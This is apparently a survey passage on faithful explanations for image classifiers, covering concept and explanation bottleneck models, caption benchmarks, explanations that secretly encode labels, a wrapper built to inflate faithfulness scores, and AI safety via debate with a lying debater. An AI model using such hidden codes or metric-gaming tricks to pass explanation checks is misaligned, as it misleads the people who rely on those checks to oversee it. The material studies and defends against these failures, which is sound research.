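We can build such a classifier in two stages. The first turns the photograph into concepts or a sentence, and the second chooses the label from these alone. The label can then depend on the image only through the explanation, so nobody has to check afterwards whether the classifier used it. If the two-stage classifier is less accurate than an ordinary one, the difference roughly measures how much the explanation left out.

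### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an old design of this kind. A network g gives the image a score for each of k concepts, and a smaller network q turns the k scores into a label, so f(x) = q(g(x)). To convert an ordinary network, they resize one layer to k units and train each unit to match one concept. This takes training images that people have marked with concepts as well as labels, but new images need no marking. There are three ways to train the two parts:

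- **Independent:** train g to predict concepts from images, and train q separately on the concepts that people marked. In use, q receives g's predictions instead.
- **Sequential:** train g first, then train q on g's predictions, so that q can adapt to g's mistakes.
- **Joint:** train both at once to minimise L_label + λL_concept, the errors on the label and on the concepts. A small λ lets g change what the scores mean if that improves the label.

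Koh and colleagues tested all three on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 yes/no concepts such as wing colour, and on knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. The network had to grade arthritis in the X-rays from 0 to 3.

| Training | Wrong species | Error in arthritis grade (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
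| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck lowers accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points on birds but does not worsen predictions on X-rays. The X-rays are a favourable case because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade.

Building the concepts into a network also works better than looking for them after training, which is how concept activation vectors are used. The bottleneck models got about 3% of the bird concepts wrong, compared with 9% for linear classifiers fitted to the ordinary network's activations.

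The loss of accuracy has since almost disappeared. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) rebuilds CLIP's vector for an image as a weighted sum of CLIP's text vectors for a few named concepts, discards whatever the sum misses, and chooses the label from the rebuilt vector. The method's accuracy averaged 86.97% over 11 datasets, against 87.38% for a linear classifier on the original vector. On ImageNet it was slightly more accurate than the linear classifier, at 84.48% against 83.90%. The reader gets a short list of concepts and weights, although the weights may carry information that the names don't express.

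### Correcting a concept

A concept bottleneck lets people change a concept score and see what happens to the label. Suppose q adds up the scores for floppy ears, long muzzle and horns as follows:

"dog" = 3 × ears + 2 × muzzle − 2 × horns, "goat" = muzzle + 3 × horns.

In a photograph of a goat with upright ears, g misclassifies a curled leaf as a floppy ear and outputs 0.9 for ears, 0.8 for muzzle and 0.6 for horns. The "dog" score is 3.1 and the "goat" score is 2.6, so f outputs "dog". Setting ears to 0 lowers the "dog" score to 0.4, and f outputs "goat".

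Unlike a heatmap, the three scores and q let a reader recompute the label without the photograph and find out that f would have output "goat" if it had not detected floppy ears. But the reader would have to see the photograph to know that the detected ear is actually a leaf.

Koh and colleagues simulated the corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the marked ones. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. When they corrected all ten, the independent model did best, which makes sense because its q had learned from the marked concepts. With λ = 0.01, corrections made the joint model's grades slightly worse, because its scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after. A reader who saw "bone spurs: 0.8" in that model's explanation could not tell that the number meant something else.

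### One list for every crow

The marks on the bird photographs were unreliable, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half of the crows had black wings, they marked every crow as having black wings. Every photograph of a species therefore has the same list of concepts, even when the bird's wings are out of view. In Hendricks and colleagues' terms, g learns to output a definition of the species rather than an explanation of the photograph. A perfectly trained g would report a white belly on a bird seen from behind. Its list would be sufficient for the classifier, and for a reader who knows birds, but some of it would not be true to the image. In their correction experiment, Koh and colleagues avoided part of this problem by changing only visible concepts. The X-rays don't have this problem because each one has its own marks.

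"Long muzzle, so dog" is faithful about the step from concepts to label, but it doesn't show why g predicted a long muzzle. A deep network like g may do so because it detects a lawn. Koh and colleagues tested whether the background affected predictions by pasting cut-out birds onto new scenes. During training, each species had its own kind of place, such as a forest path, and in the test they shuffled the places. The ordinary network got the species wrong 62.7% of the time and the bottleneck models 48% to 50%. The bottleneck models therefore relied less on the background, but their errors were still at least twice as frequent as on the original photographs. Their concept errors also doubled, to about 7%. Pasting may have made the birds harder to recognise, but much of the increase probably comes from g using the background to predict concepts.

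### Explanation bottleneck models

A fixed list can't mention anything that its designers left off. Yamaguchi and Nishida (2024), in *Explanation Bottleneck Models*, replace the list with a sentence that the model writes for each image. They start with a network that already writes captions, either BLIP or the larger LLaVA, which is built around a language model. They add a classifier that reads the sentence, then train everything together on images and labels, without any human-written explanations. Training minimises

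L_label − λ log p(e₀ | x),

where e₀ is the caption that a frozen copy of the original captioner writes for the same image, and p(e₀ | x) is the probability that the captioner in training gives to that caption. L_label rewards any sentence that helps the classifier. The other term, which they call explanation distillation, keeps the sentences close to ordinary captions.

Gradients can't pass through a choice between words, so during training the captioner outputs a blend of words at each position. This blend gradually narrows towards a single word.

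Without the distillation term, the sentences became gibberish. The model repeated "when" for a photograph of a lynx and produced a string of 2s for a yellow-bellied flycatcher. Accuracy on birds dropped from 80.99% to 61.94%, but accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed, from 67.83% to 66.58%. A classifier can evidently be nearly as accurate with gibberish explanations as with sensible ones. This is possible because the classifier had other input besides the sentence.

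### Text only, or text plus image

In Yamaguchi and Nishida's main design, the classifier receives the sentence together with features from the image network. They also tested a version that receives only the sentence. On ImageNet, the two versions compare as follows:

| Captioner | Text only | Text plus image features |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP, original captions | 9.97% | 56.04% |
| BLIP, trained on the task | 18.26% | 67.83% |
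| LLaVA-v1.5, original captions | 64.01% | 70.21% |
| LLaVA-v1.5, trained on the task | 71.41% | 72.95% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna, trained on the task | 73.73% | 74.42% |

With BLIP as the captioner, image features raise accuracy by about 50 percentage points. The sentences alone lead to the right label for fewer than one image in five, so they can't account for most of the full model's correct predictions. With LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna, the gap is only 0.69 points, but it is larger where labels depend on small details. For aircraft models, the same captioner reached 68.64% from text alone and 82.08% with image features.

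A small gap shows that the sentence would have been enough for most images, but not that a classifier with both inputs used it. Koh and colleagues warn of the same problem with concepts. If a direct path runs from the image to the label, a person can set "floppy ears" to zero while that path still responds to the ears. Only the text-only version has to base every prediction on the words.

Yamaguchi and Nishida tested a BLIP model that classifies birds using both the image and an explanation. When they replaced every explanation with random tokens of the same length, accuracy fell from 80.99% to 44.42%, which shows how well the model can still classify using only the image. They conclude that the prediction depends largely on the explanation, and that the explanation is therefore reliable.

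The full model still classified 44.42% of the birds correctly when random tokens replaced the sentences. Guessing among 200 species would give 0.5%, and random tokens contain nothing about the bird, so the image features must have produced almost all of those correct answers. The features might do better alone, since random tokens could mislead a classifier trained on fluent sentences. The text-only version with BLIP classified 19.52% of the birds correctly. The sentences do matter to the full model, but for any one photograph a reader can't tell whether the sentence or the hidden features determined the label.

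### Does the sentence name the class?

If LLaVA's sentence is "a lynx walks through the grass", the text classifier only has to copy the word "lynx". The 73.73% would then show that LLaVA can recognise a lynx, not that a description of the animal can replace the image.

The BLIP sentences that Yamaguchi and Nishida print mostly name a broader category than the label. The lynx is a "furry feline", the California gull is "a seagull with a yellow beak", and the Hummer is "a truck with off-road tires". These descriptions narrow the choice but still fit several labels, which is consistent with BLIP's low accuracy from text alone.

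The paper prints no sentences from LLaVA and doesn't report how often they name the class, but there is good reason to suspect they often do. The class name is the most useful word a sentence can contain, and nothing in the training objective discourages it. Before any training on the task, LLaVA-v1.5's captions were enough to identify 75.20% of the birds, compared with 5.53% for BLIP's. A phrase such as "small green and yellow bird" fits many of the 200 species, so captions that identify three birds out of four probably contain the species' name or something close to it. More detailed descriptions could also explain part of the difference between LLaVA and BLIP.

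A sentence that names the class lets both the classifier and the reader identify it, but gives no more reason for the prediction than the word "dog" would. We could measure the effect by deleting class names and their synonyms from the sentences, retraining the text classifier, and checking how far the 73.73% figure drops. Until someone does this, the figure is best taken as an upper limit on what the descriptive part of the sentence can support.

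### Fifty questions about each image

The captioner can learn to write the answer because the question is always the same. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by asking about 50 different multiple-choice questions per image, which the captioner doesn't see. The dataset has 33,027 questions on 657 images: photographs, documents, shopping pages and scenes for robots. A vision-language model describes each image, and a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, answers the questions from the description alone.

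Some questions are easy to answer without the image, because the right option is the most likely one. Yang and colleagues had a language model answer each question ten times without the image or a caption, and discarded the question if the model did clearly better than chance. In the test, most questions include the option "cannot answer from the caption". On a question with four other options, choosing it earns 0.30 points, while a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. A caption that leaves something out therefore scores better than one that misleads.

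To find out what the captions lost, Yang and colleagues also had the vision-language models answer the questions from the images. GPT-5 got close to 98% right. The table gives the percentage points lost when the answers came from captions instead:

| Captioner | Photographs | Documents | Shopping pages | Robot scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 29.1 |
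| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.1 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 41.8 |

Models that do about equally well on images can differ widely in how well they describe them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B were 1.1 points apart when they answered from the images, but 17.2 points apart when Qwen answered from their captions. Part of the gap between each model's image score and its caption score may come from Qwen rather than the caption, because the model itself answers from the images while Qwen answers from the captions. This part is probably small for GPT-5, which was only slightly better than Qwen at answering from the same captions.

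Captions preserve the general scene well and lose much of the geometry. For photographs, the average score across models was 88% on the type of scene, but 58% on relative position, 52% on orientation and 45% on distance. Colour and size scored about 75%, while texture and material scored about 55%. If f recognised the dog by the texture of its fur, an ordinary caption might well omit that texture.

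Longer captions help only up to a point. When captions grew from about 20 words to more than 300, scores rose by 34 points on average, but another 150 words added less than half a point. Prompts that listed the kinds of information to cover produced the longest captions, about 650 words on average, but these scored 11 points lower than captions from a prompt that just asked for a very long description. GPT-5, for instance, filled in the list like a form and gave less detail.

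These results understate how well explanations can work in one respect, because an explanation of "dog" has to support only one decision, while these captions had to support about 50. They overstate it in another, because few people would want a 300-word explanation. With captions of about 20 words, the best overall score in the main comparison was 61%, even though answering "cannot answer" to every four-option question would earn 30%.

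### Captions trained for a reader without the image

The test can also serve as a training signal. In *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model writes several captions for an image, and a small language model answers questions about the image using only the caption. Each caption's reward is the fraction of questions answered correctly, and training makes captions with above-average rewards more likely. *CapRL* uses only questions that a vision-language model answers correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. A 3-billion-parameter captioner trained on about 75,000 images produced captions about as useful for answering questions as those of a 72-billion-parameter model.

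This reward doesn't penalize invented details that no question covers, such as a blue collar on the dog. *CCCaption* (2026) uses two rewards instead. Completeness measures how many facts about the image the caption covers. Correctness, which this report calls truth to the image, measures how many of the caption's claims the image supports.

Ji, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning*, reward captions for meeting a list of criteria written for each image. A copy of the captioner writes the list from the image, some reference captions and four of the captioner's current attempts. It then checks each attempt against the list without the image, and the attempt's reward is the weighted share of criteria it meets. As the captioner improves, Ji and colleagues slowly update this copy to match.

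In the test, a language model answered questions using only the captions. Training raised the captioner, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 80.41 to 84.24 on *CaptionQA*. A model from the same family with four times as many parameters, but without this training, scored 82.92. Across five sets of questions, the captioner's average rose from 63.18 to 67.17. About half of that gain came from questions about documents, where the score rose by almost 10 points. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, it rose by only 3 points, to 50.10. Training seems to help most with content that is already text, and less with the visual details that captions tend to omit.

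All of these rewards concern the image rather than a classifier, so even a perfect caption of the dog on the lawn would not show whether f used the ears or the lawn. If f chooses its label from the caption, the reader can check whether it used the lawn by deleting the words about the lawn and running f again, without the photograph.

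## Explanations that give away the label instead of the reason

A classifier that chooses its label from the explanation alone can be right every time even if the explanation contains no reason for that label. Suppose one network, the selector, receives the whole photograph and reveals a single pixel, and a second network, the predictor, outputs "dog" or "cat" from that pixel. The selector reveals the top-left pixel of every dog photograph and the bottom-right pixel of every cat photograph. After training on these selections, the predictor outputs "dog" whenever the visible pixel is at the top left. If the selector can tell dogs from cats perfectly, the predictor is always right.

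For the dog on the lawn, E is then one brown pixel of fence. It matches the image and has a perfect sufficiency score, but the predictor would still output "dog" if we painted the pixel blue. The selector chose the label, for reasons that E leaves out, and encoded it in the pixel's position. With 50,176 possible positions, the choice of one pixel can carry about 15.6 bits, more than the ten needed to identify the label.

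### Codes that nobody designs

Such codes can arise by themselves, as Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, show for two methods called L2X and INVASE. Both train the selector and the predictor together. In its general form, the training maximises the average of

log q(y | E) − λR(s),

where q(y | E) is the probability the predictor gives to the right label y, and R(s) grows with the number of pixels in the selection s. This expression rewards accurate predictions from few pixels, whether or not the pixels are evidence. Early in training, the selector may happen to reveal the top-left pixel slightly more often for dogs. The predictor then learns to associate that position with "dog", which rewards the selector for revealing it for dogs even more often.

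Jethani and colleagues prove that if the image fully determines the label, and there are at least as many pixels as labels, the best solution reveals at most one pixel per image. The position of that pixel encodes the label, and one label can be encoded by selecting no pixels at all. Positions can also encode uncertainty, with one standing for "dog, 90%" and another for "dog, 60%".

In an experiment on 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, L2X identified 96.0% of the digits from a single pixel. A network that received the whole image identified 97.8%.

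### Testing with random subsets

If the choice of pixels encodes the label, we can't detect this by training a new predictor on the selected pixels, because the new predictor will learn the code too. This may have happened in Carter and colleagues' retraining experiment.

Jethani and colleagues' test, EVAL-X, instead uses a predictor trained on random selections of pixels. For each training image, they keep or hide each pixel with equal probability, regardless of what the image shows. The positions of the visible pixels therefore carry no information about the label, so the predictor can learn only from their values. After training, it classifies images from only the pixels the selector chose. If it is much less accurate than the selector's own predictor, the selections probably encode the label.

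They also use this idea to train a selector, REAL-X. Its predictor learns from random selections, so the selector gains nothing by developing a position code that the predictor can't read. BASE-X is a control that resembles REAL-X but trains both networks together. The results for the digits were:

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
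| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so L2X's pixels are almost useless without the code. On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, and the next best method's was 2.29.

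The intermediate scores in the table are harder to interpret. Each digit image has 784 pixels, and random hiding leaves about 392 visible, almost always between 350 and 434. EVAL-X was therefore practically never trained on images with only a few visible pixels, and it may misclassify such images even when those pixels are good evidence. This hardly matters for L2X, since no single pixel can identify a digit, but it may have lowered the other methods' scores.

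### Passing the tests without better explanations

An explanation can give away the label through the values of the features it selects and still pass EVAL-X. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, using film reviews that a classifier had labelled positive or negative. Their program uses only the predicted label from the classifier, and selects the ten words in the review that are most typical of that label in the training data. EVAL-X predicted the right label from these words 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on whole reviews. This drop is smaller than the 10% that Hsia and colleagues count as detection, so the program passes. When it selects 100 words, the gap almost disappears.

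Unlike the brown pixel, the words "dull" and "tedious" are informative, because a reader learns something true about the review from them. But the program chose them to fit a label it already had, and the classifier may have relied on other words. Given our photograph, a similar program would pick the patch that looked most like part of a dog, even if f had used the lawn.

The scores from masking are even easier to inflate. Hsia and colleagues wrapped a text classifier in a program that detects whether its input is a complete text, the highlighted words alone, or the text without them. For a complete text, the program runs the original classifier. For the highlighted words alone, it outputs the predicted label with full confidence, and for the remaining text, it gives that label zero confidence.

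They tested this on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short texts, and added the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores, reversing sufficiency so that higher is better. LIME's total rose from 0.16 to 1.00, the highest possible. The total for randomly highlighted words rose from −0.05 to 0.77, far above LIME's original score. A company that has to publish a sufficiency score could build such a program on purpose, though hardly anyone would build one by accident.

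### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define exactly what is wrong with the two-pixel code. Let e(x) be the set of pixels that the selector reveals for image x, let v be one such set, and let x_v be the values of those pixels. The explanation is encoding if, for some selections v and values a that occur with positive probability,

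P(y | x_v = a, e(x) = v) ≠ P(y | x_v = a).

The right side is the probability of label y among all images whose pixels v have the values a. The left side is the same probability among only those images for which the selector reveals those pixels. Suppose half of all images with a brown top-left pixel show dogs, and the selector reveals that pixel only when the image shows a dog. For the label "dog", the right side is then 0.5 and the left side is 1. A selector that reveals the top-left pixel of every image does not encode, because its choice carries no information. Its explanations are useless, but they do not look like better evidence than they are.

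The label y can be the true label or the one that f outputs. To explain f, we would use f's outputs.

Puli and colleagues also turn the definition into a score. Let φ be the average mutual information between the label and the fact that the selector chose v, given the values of the pixels. It is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode. Their score is

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − αφ,

where EVAL-X here means the average logarithm of the probability that its predictor gives to the label. For the two-pixel code, with equally many dogs and cats, EVAL-X is ln 0.5 = −0.69 and φ is 0.69. With α = 20, the value Puli and colleagues use, STRIPE-X is about −14.6. With accurate estimates, a non-encoding explanation can't score below −0.69 on this task, so any lower score exposes a code.

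Encoding can be much subtler than this. In one of their experiments, each image has a colour on the left and two animal photographs on the right, one above the other. If the colour is blue, the upper photograph decides whether the label is "dog" or "cat"; if it is red, the lower one does. Suppose an explanation reveals only the deciding photograph, and in this case that is the upper one, which shows a dog. If colours and animals are evenly split, 75% of images with a dog in the upper photograph are labelled "dog". Knowing that the upper photograph was selected as the explanation raises the probability of "dog" to 100%, because the selection reveals that the colour is blue.

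| What the explanation reveals | Encoding? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and deciding photograph | No | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower photograph | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Deciding photograph only | Yes | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| A patch whose position signals the label | Yes | −0.69 | −5.95 |

Puli and colleagues ran REAL-X on this task and let it reveal one of the four patches. For every image, it revealed only the deciding photograph, so its explanations encoded the label even though the method was designed to prevent this. Its predictor couldn't infer the label from a patch's position, but revealing the animal that set the label was still the best use of a single patch. A reader of these explanations would name the right label each time without learning that the colour mattered.

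Some readers would disagree with STRIPE-X's ranking of the deciding photograph below a fixed patch. The photograph omits one thing that mattered, but the patch is irrelevant to half of the images. The score's accuracy is also limited by the models that estimate φ. Puli and colleagues prove that for any encoding and any non-encoding explanation, some α puts them in the right order. But the α needed grows as the amount of encoding shrinks, and they chose 20 because it worked on examples they knew to be encoding or non-encoding.

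Language models omit the same kind of information when they select words to explain a prediction. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 short reviews that described a day with one adjective and a film with another. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the two adjectives. The model had to judge whether the film was good and list all the words it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the closing sentence, even though that sentence determined which adjective applied.

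### Choosing the evidence with the answer in hand

LIME, Grad-CAM and many other methods need a label because they measure how much each part of the input supports it. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that if a researcher supplies the true label, the method gives low scores to everything that counts against that label, so the selected features can predict it better than the full input does. In the paper's example, a patient's discharge note suggests a 55% chance of returning to hospital. If the explanation leaves out "denies" from "denies chest pain", the chance appears to be 80%.

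They tested seven such methods on heart recordings, photographs of retinas and discharge notes. On all three, a predictor trained on random subsets of features often did better with the selected features than with the full input. Part of this advantage could come from errors in the predictor, which may handle small inputs better than large ones. To estimate that part, they tested two methods that do not use the label and so can beat the full input only through such errors. These two beat it only slightly, which suggests that leakage caused most of the seven methods' advantage.

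An explanation of f normally uses the label that f predicted from the image alone. The selected features therefore can't predict the true label better than the full image on average, but they can still exaggerate f's confidence in a particular prediction. Suppose f gives a photograph 0.55 for "dog" and 0.45 for "goat" because the animal has floppy ears and small horns. An explanation for "dog" shows only the ears, from which f would give "dog" 0.90, so a reader will overestimate f's confidence in its prediction.

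Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath propose selecting features that keep the confidences for all labels close to their original values. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p(y) ln (p(y) / p_E(y)),

where p(y) is the confidence from the whole image and p_E(y) the confidence from the selection. For the ears alone, the distance is 0.41. If the ears and horns together give 0.60 and 0.40, it is only 0.005, so the explanation should include the horns. Someone who can't see the photograph needs this more than anyone, since they have no other way to discover the horns.

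In practice, the benefit of considering every label was small. When all methods explained the predicted label, the methods that considered every label did better on average for the heart recordings and retinas, but slightly worse for the discharge notes.

### Revealing one feature at a time

A selector that sees the whole image can always hide something in its choices. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, prove that a selection is free of leakage only if its probability depends on nothing but the values it reveals. Their method, called sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), meets this condition by keeping the image hidden from the selector:

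1. Start with every pixel hidden.
2. From the pixels revealed so far, decide whether to stop.
3. If not, use the same pixels to choose which to reveal next.
4. Repeat until the decision is to stop or the number of steps reaches a limit, and then predict the label from the revealed pixels.

The selector can't hide a pixel after revealing it. Otherwise it could reveal the dog's head, hide it, and then reveal a pixel that stands for "dog". The two-pixel code is impossible because the selector has no information at the first step about whether the photograph shows a dog or a cat. Anyone with E and the selector's weights could also check, without the photograph, that each choice followed from the earlier ones.

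To test whether other methods leak, Oosterhuis and colleagues used a small problem with ten yes/no features, for which they could calculate the highest accuracy possible without leakage. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and a fourth method, TabNet, all exceeded that limit. TabNet made perfect predictions from two features, although the answer depends on all ten. SUWR came close to the limit without exceeding it.

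SUWR also worked on 28 × 28 images of clothing, where it revealed patches of nine pixels. With six patches, it was more accurate than a method that reveals the same ten patches of every image. It recognised one pair of trousers from two patches, and one bag from three patches on its edges and an empty patch above it. These explanations are faithful because the predictor received nothing else, but few people would identify a bag from those four patches alone.

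The main drawback of SUWR is that it must choose the first patch without any information from the image. It can learn which patch is most useful on average, but it can't deliberately start with a dog's head, because it has no information yet about where the head is. SUWR would probably need many more patches for photographs of dogs than for small images of clothing, because the clothing fills most of the image and a dog can be anywhere. SUWR is also a new classifier. It can be trained to reproduce the labels of an existing classifier f, but its explanations will be faithful to SUWR and not necessarily to f.

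### Concept scores with hidden content

A concept bottleneck model chooses its label from concept scores alone, but these scores can also carry a code for the label. Suppose g scores a handwritten digit on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and q uses the two scores to predict whether the digit is even or odd. For a 3 or an 8, both concepts are false, so they give no reason to call either digit even or odd. But g could output 0.01 for "is a 4" when the digit is odd and 0.03 when it is even. Both scores amount to "no", so the concept error hardly changes, yet q can classify an 8 as even because its score is above 0.02.

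A reader who receives "is a 4: 0.03" can recompute the label but doesn't learn why the digit is even. Joint training encourages such codes for the same reason it does in L2X. Sequential training doesn't rule them out, since an 8 may look slightly more like a 4 than a 3 does, and q can learn to use the difference. In independent training, q learns only from the marked answers, so it can't learn what 0.03 means.

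The design limits how many scores reach q, but not what each score contains. The concept term in training only requires a score to predict its concept, so the score can carry other information too, and strictly speaking there is no bottleneck. We could create one by penalizing any information in a score beyond the concept, so that every digit other than a 4 gets nearly the same score for "is a 4". We could also round each score to yes or no before passing it to q, which removes the code completely in the digit example.

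Either change would probably lower the accuracy of a model with an incomplete list of concepts, because some of that accuracy came from the hidden content. Rounding also discards real uncertainty, such as uncertainty about a half-hidden ear. With 112 bird concepts, a jointly trained model could still encode the label in a few wrong yes/no answers.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

An explanation can give away the label by stating it. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to separate this leakage from the help that an explanation's content gives. They studied models that answer questions about text, and used another language model, T5, as a simulator to predict those models' answers. Simulatability is how well T5 predicts the answers when it is given the explanation.

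Let x be the input, ŷ the model's output and E its explanation. The simulator makes three predictions of ŷ: from x and E together, from x alone, and from E alone. We write 1[ŷ | x, E] for a value that is 1 if the first prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and likewise for the others. The explanation's effect is

1[ŷ | x, E] − 1[ŷ | x].

Subtracting the prediction from x alone removes the cases in which the simulator didn't need an explanation, like the person who says "dog" whichever part of the photograph is highlighted. Hase and colleagues then divide the explanations into leaking ones, for which the simulator can predict ŷ from E alone, and non-leaking ones. They average the effect within each group and take the mean of the two averages:

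LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁).

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. For these 90, the simulator predicts 60 outputs correctly from the inputs alone and 87 with the explanations, so LAS₁ = 27/90 = 0.30. For the other ten, it predicts 4 correctly without the explanations and 5 with them, so LAS₀ = 0.10. LAS is the average of the two, 0.20. The overall gain in accuracy is higher, at 0.28, because LAS gives the ten non-leaking explanations as much total weight as the 90 leaking ones.

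An explanation can mislead the simulator by repeating a wrong option. One question asked when people buy more products, and the answer was "economic boom", but the human-written explanation was "being able to use", which repeated one of the other options.

Hase and colleagues estimate that, by this measure, human-written explanations leaked the label about 85% of the time on CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions, and about 97% of the time on e-SNLI, where the task is to say how two sentences are related. They do not conclude that these explanations are bad.

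An explanation E "leaks" the label if the simulator can work out the label from E, whether or not E states it, so the percentages aren't necessarily alarming. "Floppy ears, a long muzzle and a collar" would leak "dog", just as the word "dog" would. When the reader has no image, leakage in Hase and colleagues' sense is close to the first half of sufficiency for the reader, which is being able to tell which label f predicted. We want explanations to have that property, so LAS doesn't measure whether a reader without the image reached the label through evidence.

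### When naming the label is harmless

If a service outputs "dog" together with E, the reader already has the label, so E can't leak it. "A dog and not a goat, because the ears hang down and there are no horns" is clearer than the same evidence without the label. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath likewise defend methods that explain one fixed label for every input. For example, a chemist who wants to know which parts of a molecule make it more likely to kill bacteria isn't trying to guess the label.

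If we measure an explanation by the reader's guess, naming the label makes the guess right whether the rest of E is good, irrelevant or missing. Deleting the label and its synonyms solves this, and a reader can also ignore the words "this is a dog" and judge the rest of E. A hidden code is harder to deal with, because a reader who receives the brown pixel doesn't know that it stands for a label and may conclude that f relied on the fence.

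Even deleting the label needs care, since the names of many bird species describe the bird. If f predicts "yellow-bellied flycatcher" and we delete every word of the name from E, we also delete any mention of the yellow belly, which may be the reason for the prediction.

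## Opposing explainers and a judge who cannot see the image

A reader who sees only a few pixels of an image depends on whoever chose them. The lower curve of a handwritten 5 looks much like the bottom of a 6, so an explainer who reveals only that curve can make a reader say "6" without showing anything false. A second explainer, who also sees the whole image and argues for "5", can respond by revealing pixels at the top right, where most 6s are blank. This example comes from OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a web article that accompanied a paper of the same name.

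The opponent changes what the evidence has to achieve. Let J = 1 mean that a judge, who plays the part of the reader, accepts the label "6". An explainer working alone needs only one selection of pixels x that persuades the judge:

∃x: J(x) = 1.

With an opponent, x must persuade the judge whatever pixels y the opponent adds:

∃x ∀y: J(x, y) = 1.

There are so many ways to select a few pixels from a digit that the first condition often holds for false labels too. The second is much harder to meet. The judge also learns something about the unrevealed pixels, because if an opponent who sees the whole image can only produce a weak reply, there is probably no strong one.

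In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) base their proposal on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They want people to be able to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors, and hiding an image from the judge is a simple way to create that gap in knowledge. They say experiments are needed to determine whether the claim holds in a given setting.

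### Six pixels of a digit

In an experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs have access to a handwritten digit that the judge can't see. One argues for the right label and the other for a wrong one. They take turns revealing one non-black pixel until the judge has four or six. The judge is a small convolutional network that the researchers trained beforehand to name digits from randomly chosen non-black pixels. The programs are untrained. They choose each pixel by trying 10,000 possible continuations and running the judge on the results.

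In the main version, the liar must name its false label before the first pixel is revealed, and the judge compares only the two named labels. Irving and colleagues play a separate game for each of the nine false labels, and the honest side loses the image if the liar wins any of these games. In the harder version, the liar doesn't have to name a label, and it wins if the judge's top choice among all ten labels is wrong.

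| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest side wins, liar names no label | Honest side wins, liar names a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Irving and colleagues summarise the six-pixel result as a rise in accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, but the two figures come from different tasks. The 59.4% is the judge's accuracy at picking the right label out of ten from randomly selected pixels. For the 88.9%, the right label had to beat one named rival at a time, and the honest side could choose pixels that ruled out that rival. The 74.4% accuracy with debate is a fairer comparison with random selection, because the judge again chose among ten labels. On that task, debate raised accuracy by 15 percentage points rather than 30. With four pixels and the honest side moving first, the gain was under three points.

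Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 passed easily for an 8, and a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters could reveal only non-black pixels. The best evidence against an 8 is a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, and the honest debater wasn't allowed to show it.

These debates were about which digit the image showed, not why a classifier f gave it a label. To explain f(x) = "dog", one debater could defend "dog" and the other "goat". This would test whether the explanation is contrastive, but the first debater could win by pointing to the ears even if f had relied on the lawn. The debate faithfully explains the prediction only if the judge's verdict is itself the prediction. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) credits Kovařík with showing how to use debate to train an image classifier.

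### Cat or dog

Irving and colleagues also designed a game for people. Two debaters look at a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them has to lie about which it is. They can say anything to the judge and draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each debater may also reveal one pixel per game, which is always genuine.

Suppose the honest debater says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar can't admit that it is an eye, so he says the animal is a dog on grass and the green is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that if it were grass, the top or bottom of the thin rectangle would also be green. The argument continues until the two disagree about a single pixel, which the honest debater reveals.

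Each debater can reveal only one pixel, but can establish many facts about the photograph without revealing any of it. If a debater misstates a pixel's colour, an opponent who knows this can win by revealing that pixel. If the opponent doesn't reveal it, the judge can treat the statement as true.

OpenAI reports that the honest side tended to win informal games, even though the players usually limited how often the judge could ask questions so that the liar had time to invent details. Irving and colleagues left formal experiments to future work.

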